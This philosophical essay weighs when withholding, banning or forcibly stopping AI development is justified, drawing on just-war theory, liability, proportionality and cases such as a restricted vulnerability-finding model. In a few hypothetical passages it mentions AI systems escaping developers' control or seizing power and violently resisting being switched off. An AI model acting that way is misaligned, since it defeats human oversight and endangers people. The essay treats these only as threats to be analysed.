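# Justifying pre-emptive action against AI development that brings both benefit and harm

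## What it means to stop AI development before it does harm

Pre-emptive action against AI development is any step that stops people from building or using an AI system before a feared harm occurs. A company takes such a step when it finishes a model and decides not to sell it. A state would take a far graver step if it destroyed a data centre in another country. Both need a justification because the AI systems that endanger people usually help people too, and preventing the harm tends to mean losing the benefit. Most of the tools for judging such a choice come from earlier philosophical work on self-defence and war, where people also have to decide whether they may do harm now to avert a harm that has not yet happened.

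Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a clear case. It is very good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. If a defender learns of such a flaw first, they can fix it and protect everyone who uses the software, but an attacker who learns of it first might shut down a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic's later post *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes cybersecurity as one of many domains in which better models "can empower attackers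 and defenders alike".

Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not require this. The company judged the catastrophic risks low and restricted the model because of the hacking ability it had shown. By October 2026 Anthropic had changed the restriction and was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, including a successor, Mythos 5.1.

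A harmful good is something that benefits people and also harms or endangers people. The phrase is a convenient label, not an established term in philosophy or law. Mythos Preview's benefit and danger come from the same capability, so removing that capability would remove both, although controls on access can reduce the danger while keeping some of the benefit. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. For example, a bank that patches its systems early is safer, while a small clinic still running the old version may be more exposed than before.

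### From withholding a release to using force

The mildest way to stop a product that brings both benefit and harm is to withhold it. The developer gives up revenue, and would-be customers go without something they never had. A government can also restrict who may use a system that is already on the market. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive was not a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes, but Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to ensure it complied. An order about some users led to all of them losing access, which is a good reason to judge an action by its foreseeable effects rather than its wording.

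Halting a training run goes further because it keeps the system from everyone, including defenders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes keeping anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. It argues for stopping at the training stage because, once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as any further training. It adds that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so limits should be conservative.

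A statutory ban takes the decision to stop away from developers and binds careful firms as well as reckless ones. The most sweeping version is the "Halt" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a worldwide, collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI that might last for decades. The paper also proposes an "Off Switch", the capacity to shut down AI systems in an emergency and to impose a moratorium if governments choose one. Building that capacity does not itself stop any development, so it needs much less justification than using it.

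Governments can go further than a ban and seize chips or servers from owners who refuse to comply. The most severe step is using force across a border. Sabotaging or bombing a foreign facility endangers engineers, guards and neighbours, and may start a war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a single project anywhere would threaten everyone, so prevention needs global enforcement. Some state may refuse to go along, so anyone who wants a worldwide ban has to think about cross-border force.

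A more drastic action needs a stronger justification because more of what it does has to be justified. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, starts from a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone, which only a justification for that harm can defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that many philosophers who deny that outcomes alone determine right and wrong think causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and intending harm is harder to justify than causing it as a side effect. A state that bombs a laboratory intentionally causes harm, while a developer who withholds a model allows some harm because flaws the model would have found stay open.

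The ranking is rough, because coercion rises more reliably along the range than total harm does. A moratorium of several decades could cause more deaths than a night raid on an empty data centre, because medicines that would have saved lives might go undiscovered.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for stopping a given AI project runs as follows:

1. The harm that the action would prevent is of a type that can justify such an action.
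2. The action would prevent enough of that harm to outweigh what the action itself costs.
3. The harm is likely enough and near enough.
4. No milder action would do.
5. The agent, whether a company, a government or a group of states, is entitled to take the action.

The agent may act if all five hold for that particular agent and action. Evidence that is good enough for a company to delay a release may fall far short of what a government needs to ban a whole line of research, so a person can consistently accept the argument for the delay and reject it for the ban.

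The premises about type and amount come from the ethics of war and defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six conditions that traditional just war theory places on going to war. A war needs a just cause, so it must aim to avert the right kind of injury. It must also be proportionate, so the good it achieves must outweigh the bad once both are given their proper moral weight. Last resort corresponds to the premise about milder actions, and legitimate authority to the premise about entitlement. Reasonable prospects of success has no separate premise because the premise about amount covers it: an action that will probably fail can be expected to prevent little harm. The premises also omit right intention, whose importance is doubtful according to the entry.

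Likelihood is not on the traditional list, but philosophers usually account for it by weighing expected harm, which is each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths, for example, counts as 100 deaths. It is hard to know whether this is the right way to treat a small chance of an enormous disaster, or how imminent a danger has to be to justify pre-emptive action.

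The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war also warns against reading its conditions as a checklist. It holds that only proportionality and last resort are strictly required. A war without a just cause or proper authority is much harder to justify, but it could still be the least awful option left. If the same is true of AI, failing to meet the premises about type and entitlement counts heavily against pre-emptive action but doesn't rule it out. Someone who treats the type premise as a strict requirement will say that no amount of lost income, for example, could justify bombing a laboratory.

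### Liability, lesser evil, proportionality and necessity

Stopping an AI project by law or force harms someone by taking their money, property, freedom or life. The ethics of defence offers two main justifications for this harm, which apply to different people.

Liability is a person's loss of the right not to be harmed in some way, because that person is responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. A man who swings his fist at a stranger on a train has no complaint if the stranger shoves him away, no claim to compensation, and no right to hit back. *Proportionality and Just Cause* (McMahan, 2014) gives two conditions for liability that concern the person's own conduct. His action must risk unjustified harm to others, and he must be morally responsible for that risk, which requires that it was reasonably foreseeable.

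Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility makes someone liable to defensive harm, and the disagreement matters for AI developers, few of whom intend any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence sets out the standard test case, in which a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill someone. She is not liable if liability requires blame. McMahan thinks she is liable, because she knowingly chose an activity that carries a small risk to others, and it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for her victim. Jonathan Quong replies that careful driving is a practice with such large overall benefits that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. A developer who tests a model thoroughly and still releases something lethal is much like this driver. But Quong's reply applies to the developer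 only if releasing powerful models is also a practice whose benefits justify the risks it imposes on everyone, which people who want to stop it deny.

Most people who lose out when a harmful good is removed are not liable on any of these views. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI system has threatened nobody, so taking the system away from her requires a lesser-evil justification, the claim that an agent may override a right because respecting it would lead to much worse harm to others. For example, a neighbour may break down the door of an empty flat to shut off a gas leak, but then owes the owner a new door because the owner never lost his right. McMahan observes in *Proportionate Defense* that the name "lesser evil" is a little misleading, because the harm averted must be substantially greater than the harm inflicted, not just slightly greater.

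Both justifications allow only a limited amount of harm. Narrow proportionality limits harm to people who are liable to some harm. A shopkeeper may grab a shoplifter by the sleeve but not break his arm. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable to it. A woman running from a mugger may knock a bystander's shopping to the ground but not push the bystander into traffic. The wide limit is much stricter. If a victim can save himself only with a grenade that will injure both his attacker and a passer-by, he may harm the attacker more than the attacker threatened to harm him, but the good he achieves must considerably exceed the harm to the passer-by. A raid on an AI laboratory would have to stay within the narrow limit for the people responsible for the project and within the wide limit for the cleaners, the neighbours and everyone who depended on the laboratory's services.

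The two justifications can also combine. Suppose a developer's partial responsibility makes him liable to a loss of up to *x*, but only a loss of *x* + *n* will stop the project. On McMahan's account, liability justifies imposing *x*, and the extra *n* is permissible only if it is justified as a lesser evil. This may well be the usual situation with AI, where many people share responsibility for a system and few bear much of it.

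Necessity is the requirement that no less harmful means would achieve the aim. Someone who can end a quarrel in a bar by walking out is not justified in ending it with a punch. (The "necessity defence" in criminal law is something else, close to a lesser-evil justification.) Necessity depends on how an action compares with other means to the same end, while proportionality depends on how it compares with doing nothing about the threat. In McMahan's example, a person can escape a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher. The killing is necessary but disproportionate, so it is wrong and the victim has to put up with the pinch. Similarly, proof that only a ban would prevent some harm from AI would not show that the ban was justified.

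Judging necessity can also involve weighing harm against the chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence describes a victim who has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he kills his attacker and a 0.1 chance if he breaks the attacker's arm. Killing seems necessary in that case, but perhaps not if breaking the arm gave him a 0.7 chance. By the same reasoning, access controls that stop most attackers could make a total ban unnecessary, even if the ban would stop a few more.

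"Doing nothing" is hard to define. In his later chapter, McMahan concludes that there is probably no general formula for this baseline, partly because a second cause would sometimes have produced the same harm anyway. Such cases may well be common in AI development. If one company abandons a model and a rival trains a similar one six months later, the first company may have prevented six months of harm, or none.

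### Pre-emptive and preventive action

Writers on war use "pre-emptive" more narrowly, for a war that anticipates an imminent attack. They call a war "preventive" if it begins before the enemy has any realistic plan to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war grants that a preventive war could in principle be a last resort, but argues that states almost always overestimate what force will achieve, and that international law should therefore keep its restrictions. Its example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

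The distinction between pre-emptive and preventive force suits armies better than AI. An AI developer usually has no plan to attack anyone, and the harm may come from a customer's misuse or from a system that its makers cannot control, so there may be no enemy preparations to watch for. A company also does not have to show that disaster is imminent before withholding its own product. In this report, "pre-emptive action" therefore covers every step from withholding a release to using force, however distant the harm. "Preventive force" keeps its narrower meaning of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. Attacking a foreign laboratory before it had trained a dangerous system would normally count as preventive force, which ethicists of war regard with the most suspicion.

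## Which types of reason can justify stopping AI

A government might want to stop an AI project because it could kill people, put them out of work or give another country an economic lead. The type premise implies that these reasons differ in kind as well as strength, and that some cannot justify certain actions however strong they are. The premise comes from the ethics of war, where the action to be justified is killing, so it needs some adjustment before it can apply to a moratorium or a product ban.

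### Just cause as a restriction on type

McMahan set out the idea in 2005 by slightly changing the plot of *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose Raskolnikov kills the miserly moneylender and divides her money among many poor people. Each benefits significantly, and their combined gains greatly exceed the harm to her. Most people think this is the wrong kind of justification for killing someone, no matter how many poor people benefit. McMahan argued that a government likewise cannot justify a war on the grounds that it would stimulate the world economy, however large the stimulus.

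A rule like this is a type restriction, meaning that only certain kinds of aim can justify the action, however much good other aims would achieve. McMahan proposed that the traditional requirement of just cause is purely a type restriction, and that scale belongs to proportionality, a separate amount restriction. If just cause already required a very great good, and proportionality then required a good great enough to outweigh the harm, theorists would be counting the size of the good twice. On this view, a country can have a just cause that is far too small to fight over, such as keeping an acre of land used as a rubbish dump.

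To find which types of reason can justify war, McMahan started from what one person may do to another. Most people accept that a woman may kill an attacker if nothing else will stop him from wrongfully killing, torturing, raping, kidnapping or enslaving her. Many would add permanent expulsion from her home. Ordinary theft does not justify killing, but McMahan thought that wrongfully reducing someone to utter destitution might. Since war kills and maims people, only preventing or correcting wrongs this serious could be a just cause.

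The targets must also be responsible for the wrong, and so liable to attack. McMahan used this condition to rule out wars to spread democracy. Failing to run their country democratically does not make people liable to be killed, although a government that forcibly stops its people from governing themselves might be liable.

He did not treat the restriction as absolute. In one of his cases, a country can survive an invasion only by stationing troops on a small neighbour's territory, and the neighbour has the right to refuse. War against the neighbour might still be the lesser evil, even without a just cause. But it would have to stay within the wide limit, because everyone the army targets is innocent.

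### Benefits that do not count

If a war has a proper aim but would kill too many people for that aim alone to justify it, could some other benefit help justify it?

Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), argues that most other benefits cannot help to justify a war. His main example is a war that would lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. This gain, though real, cannot make a disproportionate war proportionate. The same is true of faster scientific research and the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and want a real fight. His later chapter *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) adds the profound art that a war might inspire. McMahan, in *Just War*, likewise argues that comradeship and the exhilaration of combat cannot help to justify killing civilians on the other side.

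Hurka finds far fewer limits on which harms count against a war. They include causing a recession, hampering research and preventing the creation of great art. By the same reasoning, someone proposing to bomb a data centre would have to count the interruption of medical research against the bombing, but could not count the jobs it saved in its favour.

Some benefits beyond the main aim do count. Hurka distinguishes sufficient just causes, which can justify fighting on their own, from contributing just causes, which add weight only once a sufficient cause exists. He thinks most people would have condemned a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But once the Taliban had harboured terrorists, ending that repression counted in favour of the 2001 war. Disarming an aggressor and deterring future ones are also contributing causes.

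Whether a benefit counts in favour of war also depends on its source. Suppose a country cuts off its own oil exports, as it has a legal right to do, and causes a recession elsewhere. Preventing that recession does not count in favour of war, even as a contributing cause. But if Iraq had occupied both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1990 and stopped their oil production, preventing a resulting recession would have counted, because the harm would have come from unjust aggression. In the later chapter, Hurka suggests that economic goods may count when they result from achieving the just cause, but not when they result only from the means, such as spending on weapons. He does not find a principle that unifies the contributing causes, which he describes as "just the items on a list".

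### The No Sense Argument and its retraction

McMahan's position in 2005 was stricter than Hurka's. He reasoned that only certain goods can justify the killing that war involves. If any other good counted in favor of a war, a good that cannot justify the killing would be helping to justify it, which, he wrote, "makes no sense". Philosophers now call this the No Sense Argument. It implies, for example, that if nobody may kill to stop a government from forcing women to wear veils, then ending that rule adds nothing to the case for a war with some other just cause.

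Hurka disagreed, and in *Liability and Just Cause* (2007) he defends disarmament, deterrence and the prevention of lesser humanitarian crimes as legitimate aims of war, even against people who have no liability specifically connected to those aims. McMahan had himself repudiated the argument by 2009. The philosopher Frances Kamm still examined it in *Ethics for Enemies* (2011), and McMahan responded in 2014 with a full account of its errors.

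In Kamm's counterexample, state A wrongfully attacks state B. To stop the attack, B would have to kill more of A's soldiers than its own defence can justify. If B does not stop the attack, deterrence will weaken and a third state, C, will attack A and kill all those soldiers and many others. Kamm thinks B may fight. If she is right, saving people from C helps to justify killing A's soldiers, although the soldiers have done nothing that makes them liable to be killed for that purpose.

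McMahan's diagnosis relies on the distinction between narrow and wide proportionality, which he had not yet drawn when he first made the argument. The argument works for narrow proportionality. If the justification for harming a man is that he is liable, only the prevention of wrongs for which he is responsible can weigh against the harm to him. The argument fails for wide proportionality, because other goods can help make it the lesser evil to harm people who are not liable. For example, suppose America's entry into the Second World War had predictably made some Americans poorer and others much richer. McMahan thinks the gains could have outweighed the losses, even though the gains were not part of the war's just cause. In Kamm's case, liability justifies part of the killing, and the rest may be the lesser evil if it saves far more people than it kills.

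The second mistake he found was to assume that each part of a just cause must be grave enough on its own to justify killing. Many lesser wrongs by one government might together be enough.

Suppose the police shut down a laboratory whose managers are recklessly building a system that could help someone start a pandemic, and the closure also lowers electricity bills in the town. On the corrected view, the cheaper electricity does not help show that the managers are liable to lose their business, because they did no wrong by using power. But the authorities may weigh it against the earnings lost by the café across the road. The retraction still does not justify Raskolnikov's killing, because McMahan continues to accept that some benefits carry no weight against some harms. He now thinks this is mainly a matter of justice in how harms and benefits are distributed among different people.

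Kamm places a further limit on these additional goods. Suppose a just cause is important enough to justify *n* civilian deaths as a side effect, but achieving it will kill *n* + *x*, where *x* is much smaller than *n*. The war will also save 2*n* other civilians. She tentatively concludes that fighting is permissible, because the just cause cannot be achieved without the extra deaths. But if the army could achieve its aim by killing only *n*, in her view it may not kill another *x* to save the 2*n*. McMahan agrees that the extra killing is harder to justify then, mainly because the army would be using those deaths as a means, but he thinks saving so many people might justify it anyway. Hurka, in *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War* (2014), likewise argues that aims such as disarmament and deterrence can justify additional harm.

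This disagreement would matter to a state planning to disable a lethal AI project. If cutting off the electricity would be enough, Kamm's view rules out a more destructive strike that the state prefers because it would bring some other benefit. On McMahan's view, the strike might be permissible, but only if the other benefit could justify the extra destruction by itself.

### Whether type is really amount in disguise

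In *Just Cause and 'Right Intention'* (2014), Uwe Steinhoff treats proportionality as part of just cause, so on his account nobody can know whether a war has a just cause without weighing its effects. Suppose an attacker is about to destroy a woman's arm, and she could save it just as safely by knocking him down as by killing him. A theorist who defines just cause by a list of qualifying aims would say that she has a just cause for killing him but would be wrong to do it. Steinhoff says that she has no just cause for killing him. He worries that politicians and soldiers will not grasp the idea that they can have a just cause and still not be allowed to act on it.

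The same misunderstanding could easily arise with AI. Someone who hears that preventing human extinction is a just cause may think this permits attacking a laboratory, although nobody has yet shown that the attack would work or would prevent more harm than it caused.

Steinhoff also objects more directly that McMahan can only say which wrongs are of the right type by saying that they are serious enough to justify killing, and seriousness is a matter of amount. McMahan had admitted in the same 2005 article that this gave scale a role, but Steinhoff replies that "conceding a contradiction does not make it go away". If restrictions on type are really restrictions on amount, then enough unemployment could justify a military strike.

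Hurka gives a case that partly answers this. Neither one person nor a million people may kill to escape being tickled. Numbers make some difference, since a large enough group might be allowed to break the tickler's arm. But if only the total harm mattered, enough ticklings would justify killing. The type restriction therefore depends on how badly each victim would fare, which is a quantity, as Steinhoff says, but a different one from the total. This will not persuade anyone who believes that small harms always add up.

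A better reply compares harms of the same size. In Hurka's oil cases, the recession could be equally deep whether a country withholds its own oil or conquers its neighbours and withholds theirs. Preventing the recession counts in favour of war only if there has been a conquest, because only then has somebody wrongfully caused it. The size of the harm can't explain that difference. Similarly, a thousand translators might lose their living because an AI company offers a cheaper service, or because the company's software has sabotaged their accounts. Their losses could be identical, but only the sabotage would give them any claim to use defensive force against the company.

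The objection therefore succeeds against McMahan's claim that just cause has nothing to do with scale, but not against type restrictions in general. Steinhoff's definition of just cause starts from an injustice, or from an agreement between the parties to fight, and a rise in GDP is neither. He also allows for wars of necessity against an enemy that has violated nobody's rights, such as one's own malfunctioning robot army. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control would be a similar case. If the system has no rights, nobody needs to show that it is liable before destroying it. The difficult questions concern the people who own the hardware, guard it or live next to it.

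### From killing to banning a product

A company that withdraws a chatbot does not normally kill anyone, so a rule about what can justify killing does not apply directly. Steinhoff similarly argues that an army that could fight with non-lethal weapons and kill nobody would not need an aim that could justify killing. In 2005, McMahan had already allowed that lesser benefits might be weighed against war's lesser harms, those other than killing and maiming, so long as only the gravest reasons were weighed against the deaths. But he doubted that anyone could separate the effects of a real war finely enough to apply this distinction.

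The separation is easier for a product ban. A sensible rule is that a reason can offset a harm only if that type of reason could justify inflicting the harm. Protecting jobs cannot justify shooting a programmer, but it might justify reducing her employer's sales. Governments already limit shop opening hours and protect old buildings for reasons that could not justify killing anyone.

A ban can still fail this test, because some bans lead to deaths. Suppose a law to protect radiologists' jobs takes away a system that finds tumours they miss. Some patients who would have lived will die, and the radiologists' salaries seem to be the wrong kind of reason to weigh against those lives. The law also prevents a willing hospital from helping these patients, which is more like pulling a rope away from a drowning man than failing to throw him one. This weakens any reply that the government only allows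 them to die of cancer. A ban on AI-written pop songs doesn't raise this problem, so whether lesser reasons are enough depends on what the ban takes away and from whom.

The reason for a ban on AI development has to justify the penalties that a peaceful offender would face. Someone might object that it must also justify killing, because every law depends on lethal force in the end. A developer who ignores the ban receives a fine and then a court order, and if he barricades himself in his office with a gun, the police may shoot him. But they shoot him because he is threatening them, and that threat has to justify the shooting. If the ban itself needed a reason worth killing for, most ordinary regulation would be unjustified too.

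### Sorting the reasons for stopping AI

The table below lists the most severe action that each reason could support by itself, assuming that the harm is great, likely and near enough and that no milder action would work.

| Reason | Most severe action it could support alone | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Military force | Who is responsible, and whether force is the lesser evil if nobody is |
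| Loss of human control | Military force in some cases | Whether people could still take control back peacefully |
| Domination | Military force | Whether the victims would have a right to rebel |
| Manipulation | Legal ban | Whether it leads to graver harms |
| Unemployment | Legal ban | Whether the ban costs lives, and whether job losses mean destitution |
| Cultural decline | Legal ban on particular products | Whether the ban costs anything graver than money or convenience |
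| A rival's advantage | Refusing to help the rival | What the rival would do with its lead |

Preventing deaths is the clearest example of a reason that can justify stopping AI. Preventing wrongful killing is on every list of just causes, and the proposals for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI are based mainly on the danger of human extinction. Critics of those proposals can accept that this is the right type of reason and still dispute every other part of the argument. But if no one is morally responsible for the danger, force can be justified only as the lesser evil.

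Loss of human control is harder to classify because it could take very different forms. It would clearly qualify if AI systems killed or enslaved people. The answer is less clear if they ran the economy and the government, kept everyone comfortable and could not be removed. This case resembles the old problem of bloodless invasion, in which an aggressor wants only to replace a country's government and will kill nobody unless people resist. The philosophers Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that the political rights at stake are not important enough to justify killing, just as voters may not kill a man who tries to stop them from voting.

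Hurka replies that an invasion differs from the voting case in three ways. It violates the rights of millions of people for years, it comes with a threat to kill anyone who resists, and it intrudes on a country that its citizens regard as a kind of home. He thinks these features together can justify killing even if none of them could alone. All three would be present if AI systems seized control and used violence against anyone who tried to switch them off. They would be largely absent if people gradually handed decisions over to AI because it made better ones, and could still take back control. A legislature might reasonably prohibit that kind of delegation, but it would be hard to say whom anyone could justifiably attack to stop it.

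In cases of domination, some people use AI to rule over others, so there is less doubt about who is responsible. McMahan judges intervention against a tyrannical government by whether its victims would be justified in armed rebellion, and the same test is useful here. People would have a strong case for rebelling against a government that used AI to imprison its opponents without trial, but a weak one for rebelling against a company that had become annoyingly hard to avoid. Competition law might be an appropriate response to the company.

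Manipulation usually does not justify force, since nobody may kill a man merely for lying to customers or voters. It is still wrong, and preventing it is a normal reason for regulation. On Hurka's view, it might also be a contributing cause. If a state already had sufficient reason to destroy a system that was about to kill people, the system's deception of millions of others might count in favour of destroying it. Manipulation that drives people to suicide or helps a dictator take power should be classed with deaths or domination.

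Job losses harm people without necessarily wronging them. A firm that replaces its accountants with software is usually exercising a legal right, like a country that stops exporting its own oil. That makes unemployment a poor reason for violence, but a legislature could still slow the change or even prohibit it, at least where the ban would not lead to deaths. Unemployment could become a more serious kind of reason if someone wrongfully left the unemployed destitute, for example by seizing the income that was supposed to support them.

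Cultural decline can justify only milder action. If the art that a war would inspire cannot help to justify the war, it is hard to see how protecting art from AI could justify a raid on a data centre. A publisher may still refuse AI-written novels, and a school may keep chatbots out of its literature classes. A legislature could perhaps even ban a product that made cultural life worse, if its users would lose little more than some entertainment. But cultural decline would not justify halting the development of general-purpose AI, because that would also take away medical and scientific uses.

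A rival's advantage is not in itself the right type of harm to justify stopping AI. A company is not treated unjustly when a competitor builds a better model, and neither is a country. Hurka counts even weapons that an enemy might one day use aggressively as only a contributing cause for war, and he concludes that Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. If the rival would use its lead to kill or dominate people, those harms are the reason for acting, and the state has to show that the rival would inflict them.

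A state may have a good reason to act and still act for a bad one. *War for the Wrong Reasons* (Blum and Goldberg 2014) discusses an example of Kamm's in which Germany begins a genocidal war against Norway, and an imaginary country, Weden, attacks Germany to obtain cheap oil. Weden's leaders know that their attack will stop the genocide. They would not have attacked otherwise, but only because stopping the genocide gives them cover. Kamm thinks the attack is permissible. By the same reasoning, a state could permissibly destroy a rival's lethal AI project to protect its own companies' lead, as long as it would have held back if the project had been safe.

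Blum and Goldberg are not convinced. They point out that criminal law in many American states denies a plea of self-defence to someone who provoked a fight as a pretext for violence. They acknowledge that Kamm's example contains no provocation. But a state that pushed a rival into skipping safety tests as an excuse to attack it would be much like the person who provokes the fight.

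## How much harm must be prevented, and how lost benefits count

A state can have the right type of reason for acting, but that reason can be too weak to justify the action. In McMahan's example, a neighbour is about to capture an acre that its owners use as a garbage dump and the neighbour regards as a holy site. The owners would be wrong to go to war over it. McMahan adds that critics could have made a similar objection to Britain's war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Defenders of that war replied that Britain was also deterring other small acts of aggression.

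The same limit applies between two people, which is why nobody may kill to escape a painful pinch. By the same reasoning, a government could not burn down a company's offices to stop it from sending spam, even if nothing else would stop the spam. McMahan argues in *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors* that the limit even requires a victim to let an attacker kill her if her only defence would also kill five bystanders.

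The number of people harmed can matter even when all of them are partly responsible for the threat. McMahan imagines a thousand people who threaten the same innocent victim one after another, each through bad luck, like the careful driver who loses control of her car. The victim will survive only if she kills them all. If we should compare her with each of them separately, as Kamm proposes for wrongdoers, then a victim who may kill one may kill all thousand. McMahan finds this implausible, and would even for a hundred. The philosopher David Rodin suggests that although each of them may be liable, their deaths still count for something, and enough of them add up to a greater evil than the victim's death. An AI company may have thousands of employees who each bear a little responsibility for its product. Putting them all out of work to save one outsider's job would be disproportionate, even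 if each of them were liable to lose a job.

### A system that would kill 20,000 people and save 15,000

Suppose a government can stop an AI system that would otherwise cause 20,000 deaths. The system is also designing a medicine. Stopping the system would delay the medicine by several years, and 15,000 people whom the medicine would have saved would die in that time. Assume that these numbers are certain, that everyone involved would lose the same amount by dying, and that no milder action would work.

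A plain sum counts every death equally. By that sum, the government should stop the system, because doing so would prevent 20,000 deaths and lead to 15,000 others, saving 5,000 lives overall.

Many philosophers reject the plain sum because they give more weight to doing harm than to allowing it. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka explains that such views may permit killing one innocent person to save a hundred or a thousand others, but not to save two. He thinks just war theory uses a milder version for deaths that an army foresees but does not intend. Suppose the right ratio is three to one, and that delaying the patients' medicine counts as doing harm to them. Their deaths then count as 45,000, and the government is not permitted to stop the system.

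A third rule treats the medicine as a withheld benefit. The disease kills the patients, and the government only fails to save them, so their deaths do not get triple weight. If they get the same weight as the deaths the government prevents, the result is the plain sum again. Some people would give the patients' deaths less weight because they think preventing harm is more important than providing benefits. At one third of the weight, the 15,000 deaths count as 5,000.

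| Rule | Weighted cost of the delay | May the government stop the system? | Deaths from delay at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 15,000 | Yes | 20,000 |
| Harm done counts three times | 45,000 | No | About 6,700 |
| Benefit withheld counts one third | 5,000 | Yes | 60,000 |

The ratio of three is only an illustration, and Hurka doubts that anyone can make such judgements precisely. But at that ratio, the delay counts nine times as much when described as harm done rather than as a benefit withheld, a larger difference than most disputes about the number of deaths would make.

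The calculation also needs a baseline. Hurka's example is a war that would kill 10,000 civilians but remove a dictator who would otherwise kill 100,000, for a net saving of 90,000 lives. Hurka compares a war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. Suppose two countries are considering identical wars, and one would otherwise spend the money on its poor while the other would spend it on tax cuts for the rich. If the baseline were whatever each government would otherwise do, the more generous country would have a weaker case for war, which would be strange. On Hurka's approach, a regulator need not count the vaccinations it could have bought with its enforcement budget, but it must still count the delayed medicine, because stopping the system causes the delay.

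### Whether a pause harms the people it leaves uncured

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) set out how many lives might be lost by delaying advanced AI. In a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that policy should usually favour the billions of people alive now or soon to be born, and that a pause would gravely harm them by delaying medical progress. He thinks a government that forcibly prevents companies from speeding up medicine harms patients, just as a gunman does if he stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies. He doesn't think a person who merely chooses not to do medical research harms patients in this way.

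An opponent replied that blocking a benefit by force doesn't make its loss a harm to the people who would have received it. Forcing a scientist to retire early harms her, but not the people who might have used her next discovery, because they had no right to her work. Nobody sues an agency for refusing a research grant, though they might well sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer. The opponent also objected that calling lost benefits "harm" puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation, since a policy that harms people needs a stronger justification than one that fails to help them.

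The surgeon is a good comparison when the medicine exists and a company is about to give it to a particular patient, but the retired scientist is a better one when people only hope that the medicine will be developed. Neither case includes a counterpart to the 20,000 people the AI system would kill. Suppose the surgeon can reach the hospital in time only by driving through a crowd. A police officer who stops the car has used force to prevent the operation, and the patient dies. But the patient had no right to be saved in that way, so it seems wrong to treat the officer as though she had attacked the patient.

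This suggests that triple weight is inappropriate when the same system produces both the benefit and the danger, and nobody can separate them. The 15,000 deaths should still count fully, because the patients lose as much by dying as anyone else. If the company could design the medicine on a safe, isolated system, and the government shut that down too, the government would be much more like the gunman.

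Applying triple weight to everyone also leads to the odd result that the developer may not release the system and the government may not stop the release. Releasing it would do 20,000 deaths' worth of harm, which would count as 60,000 against 15,000 lives saved. Stopping the release would delay the benefits, and that delay would count as 45,000 deaths against the 20,000 prevented.

A developer that halts its own work is usually withholding its own help, which is easier to justify than obstructing someone else's. The exception is when patients already depend on the developer, just as a surgeon may decline a case but may not leave halfway through the operation.

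### Why a strong asymmetry proves too much

A rule that weighs harms much more heavily than benefits has consequences far from AI. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, shows that it can condemn having children:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
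3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of being born are not, on average, dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, having children is wrong.

If benefits must outweigh harms by three to one, it would be wrong to create a child whose life contained twice as much pleasure as pain. The philosopher David Benatar's better-known argument against procreation depends on the claim that most lives are very bad, but this one doesn't. D'Alessandro worries that an AI system built to follow such a principle might decide that human extinction was desirable. He doesn't recommend the conclusion himself.

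One way to avoid this problem is to apply the asymmetry only when one person bears the harm and another gets the benefit. It would then still cover a pause, where the patients lose and other people gain, but not the pains and pleasures of a single life. This restriction does not resolve a related argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Driving to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive children, and therefore which children exist, and those children and their descendants will do enormous amounts of harm and good. If harms we cause count for much more than benefits, we should apparently do as little as possible.

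D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it only if the behaviour raises somebody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Driving to the shops may change who exists, but apart from the small risk of an accident, it makes nobody's prospects worse. A pause is harder to excuse on this principle, because delaying a treatment by ten years may worsen the prospects of a 70-year-old with heart disease. Whether the government has harmed her still depends on whether she had a claim to that treatment.

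### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom comes close to simply adding up the gains and losses. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only people who already exist and asks which choice would give them the longest expected lives.

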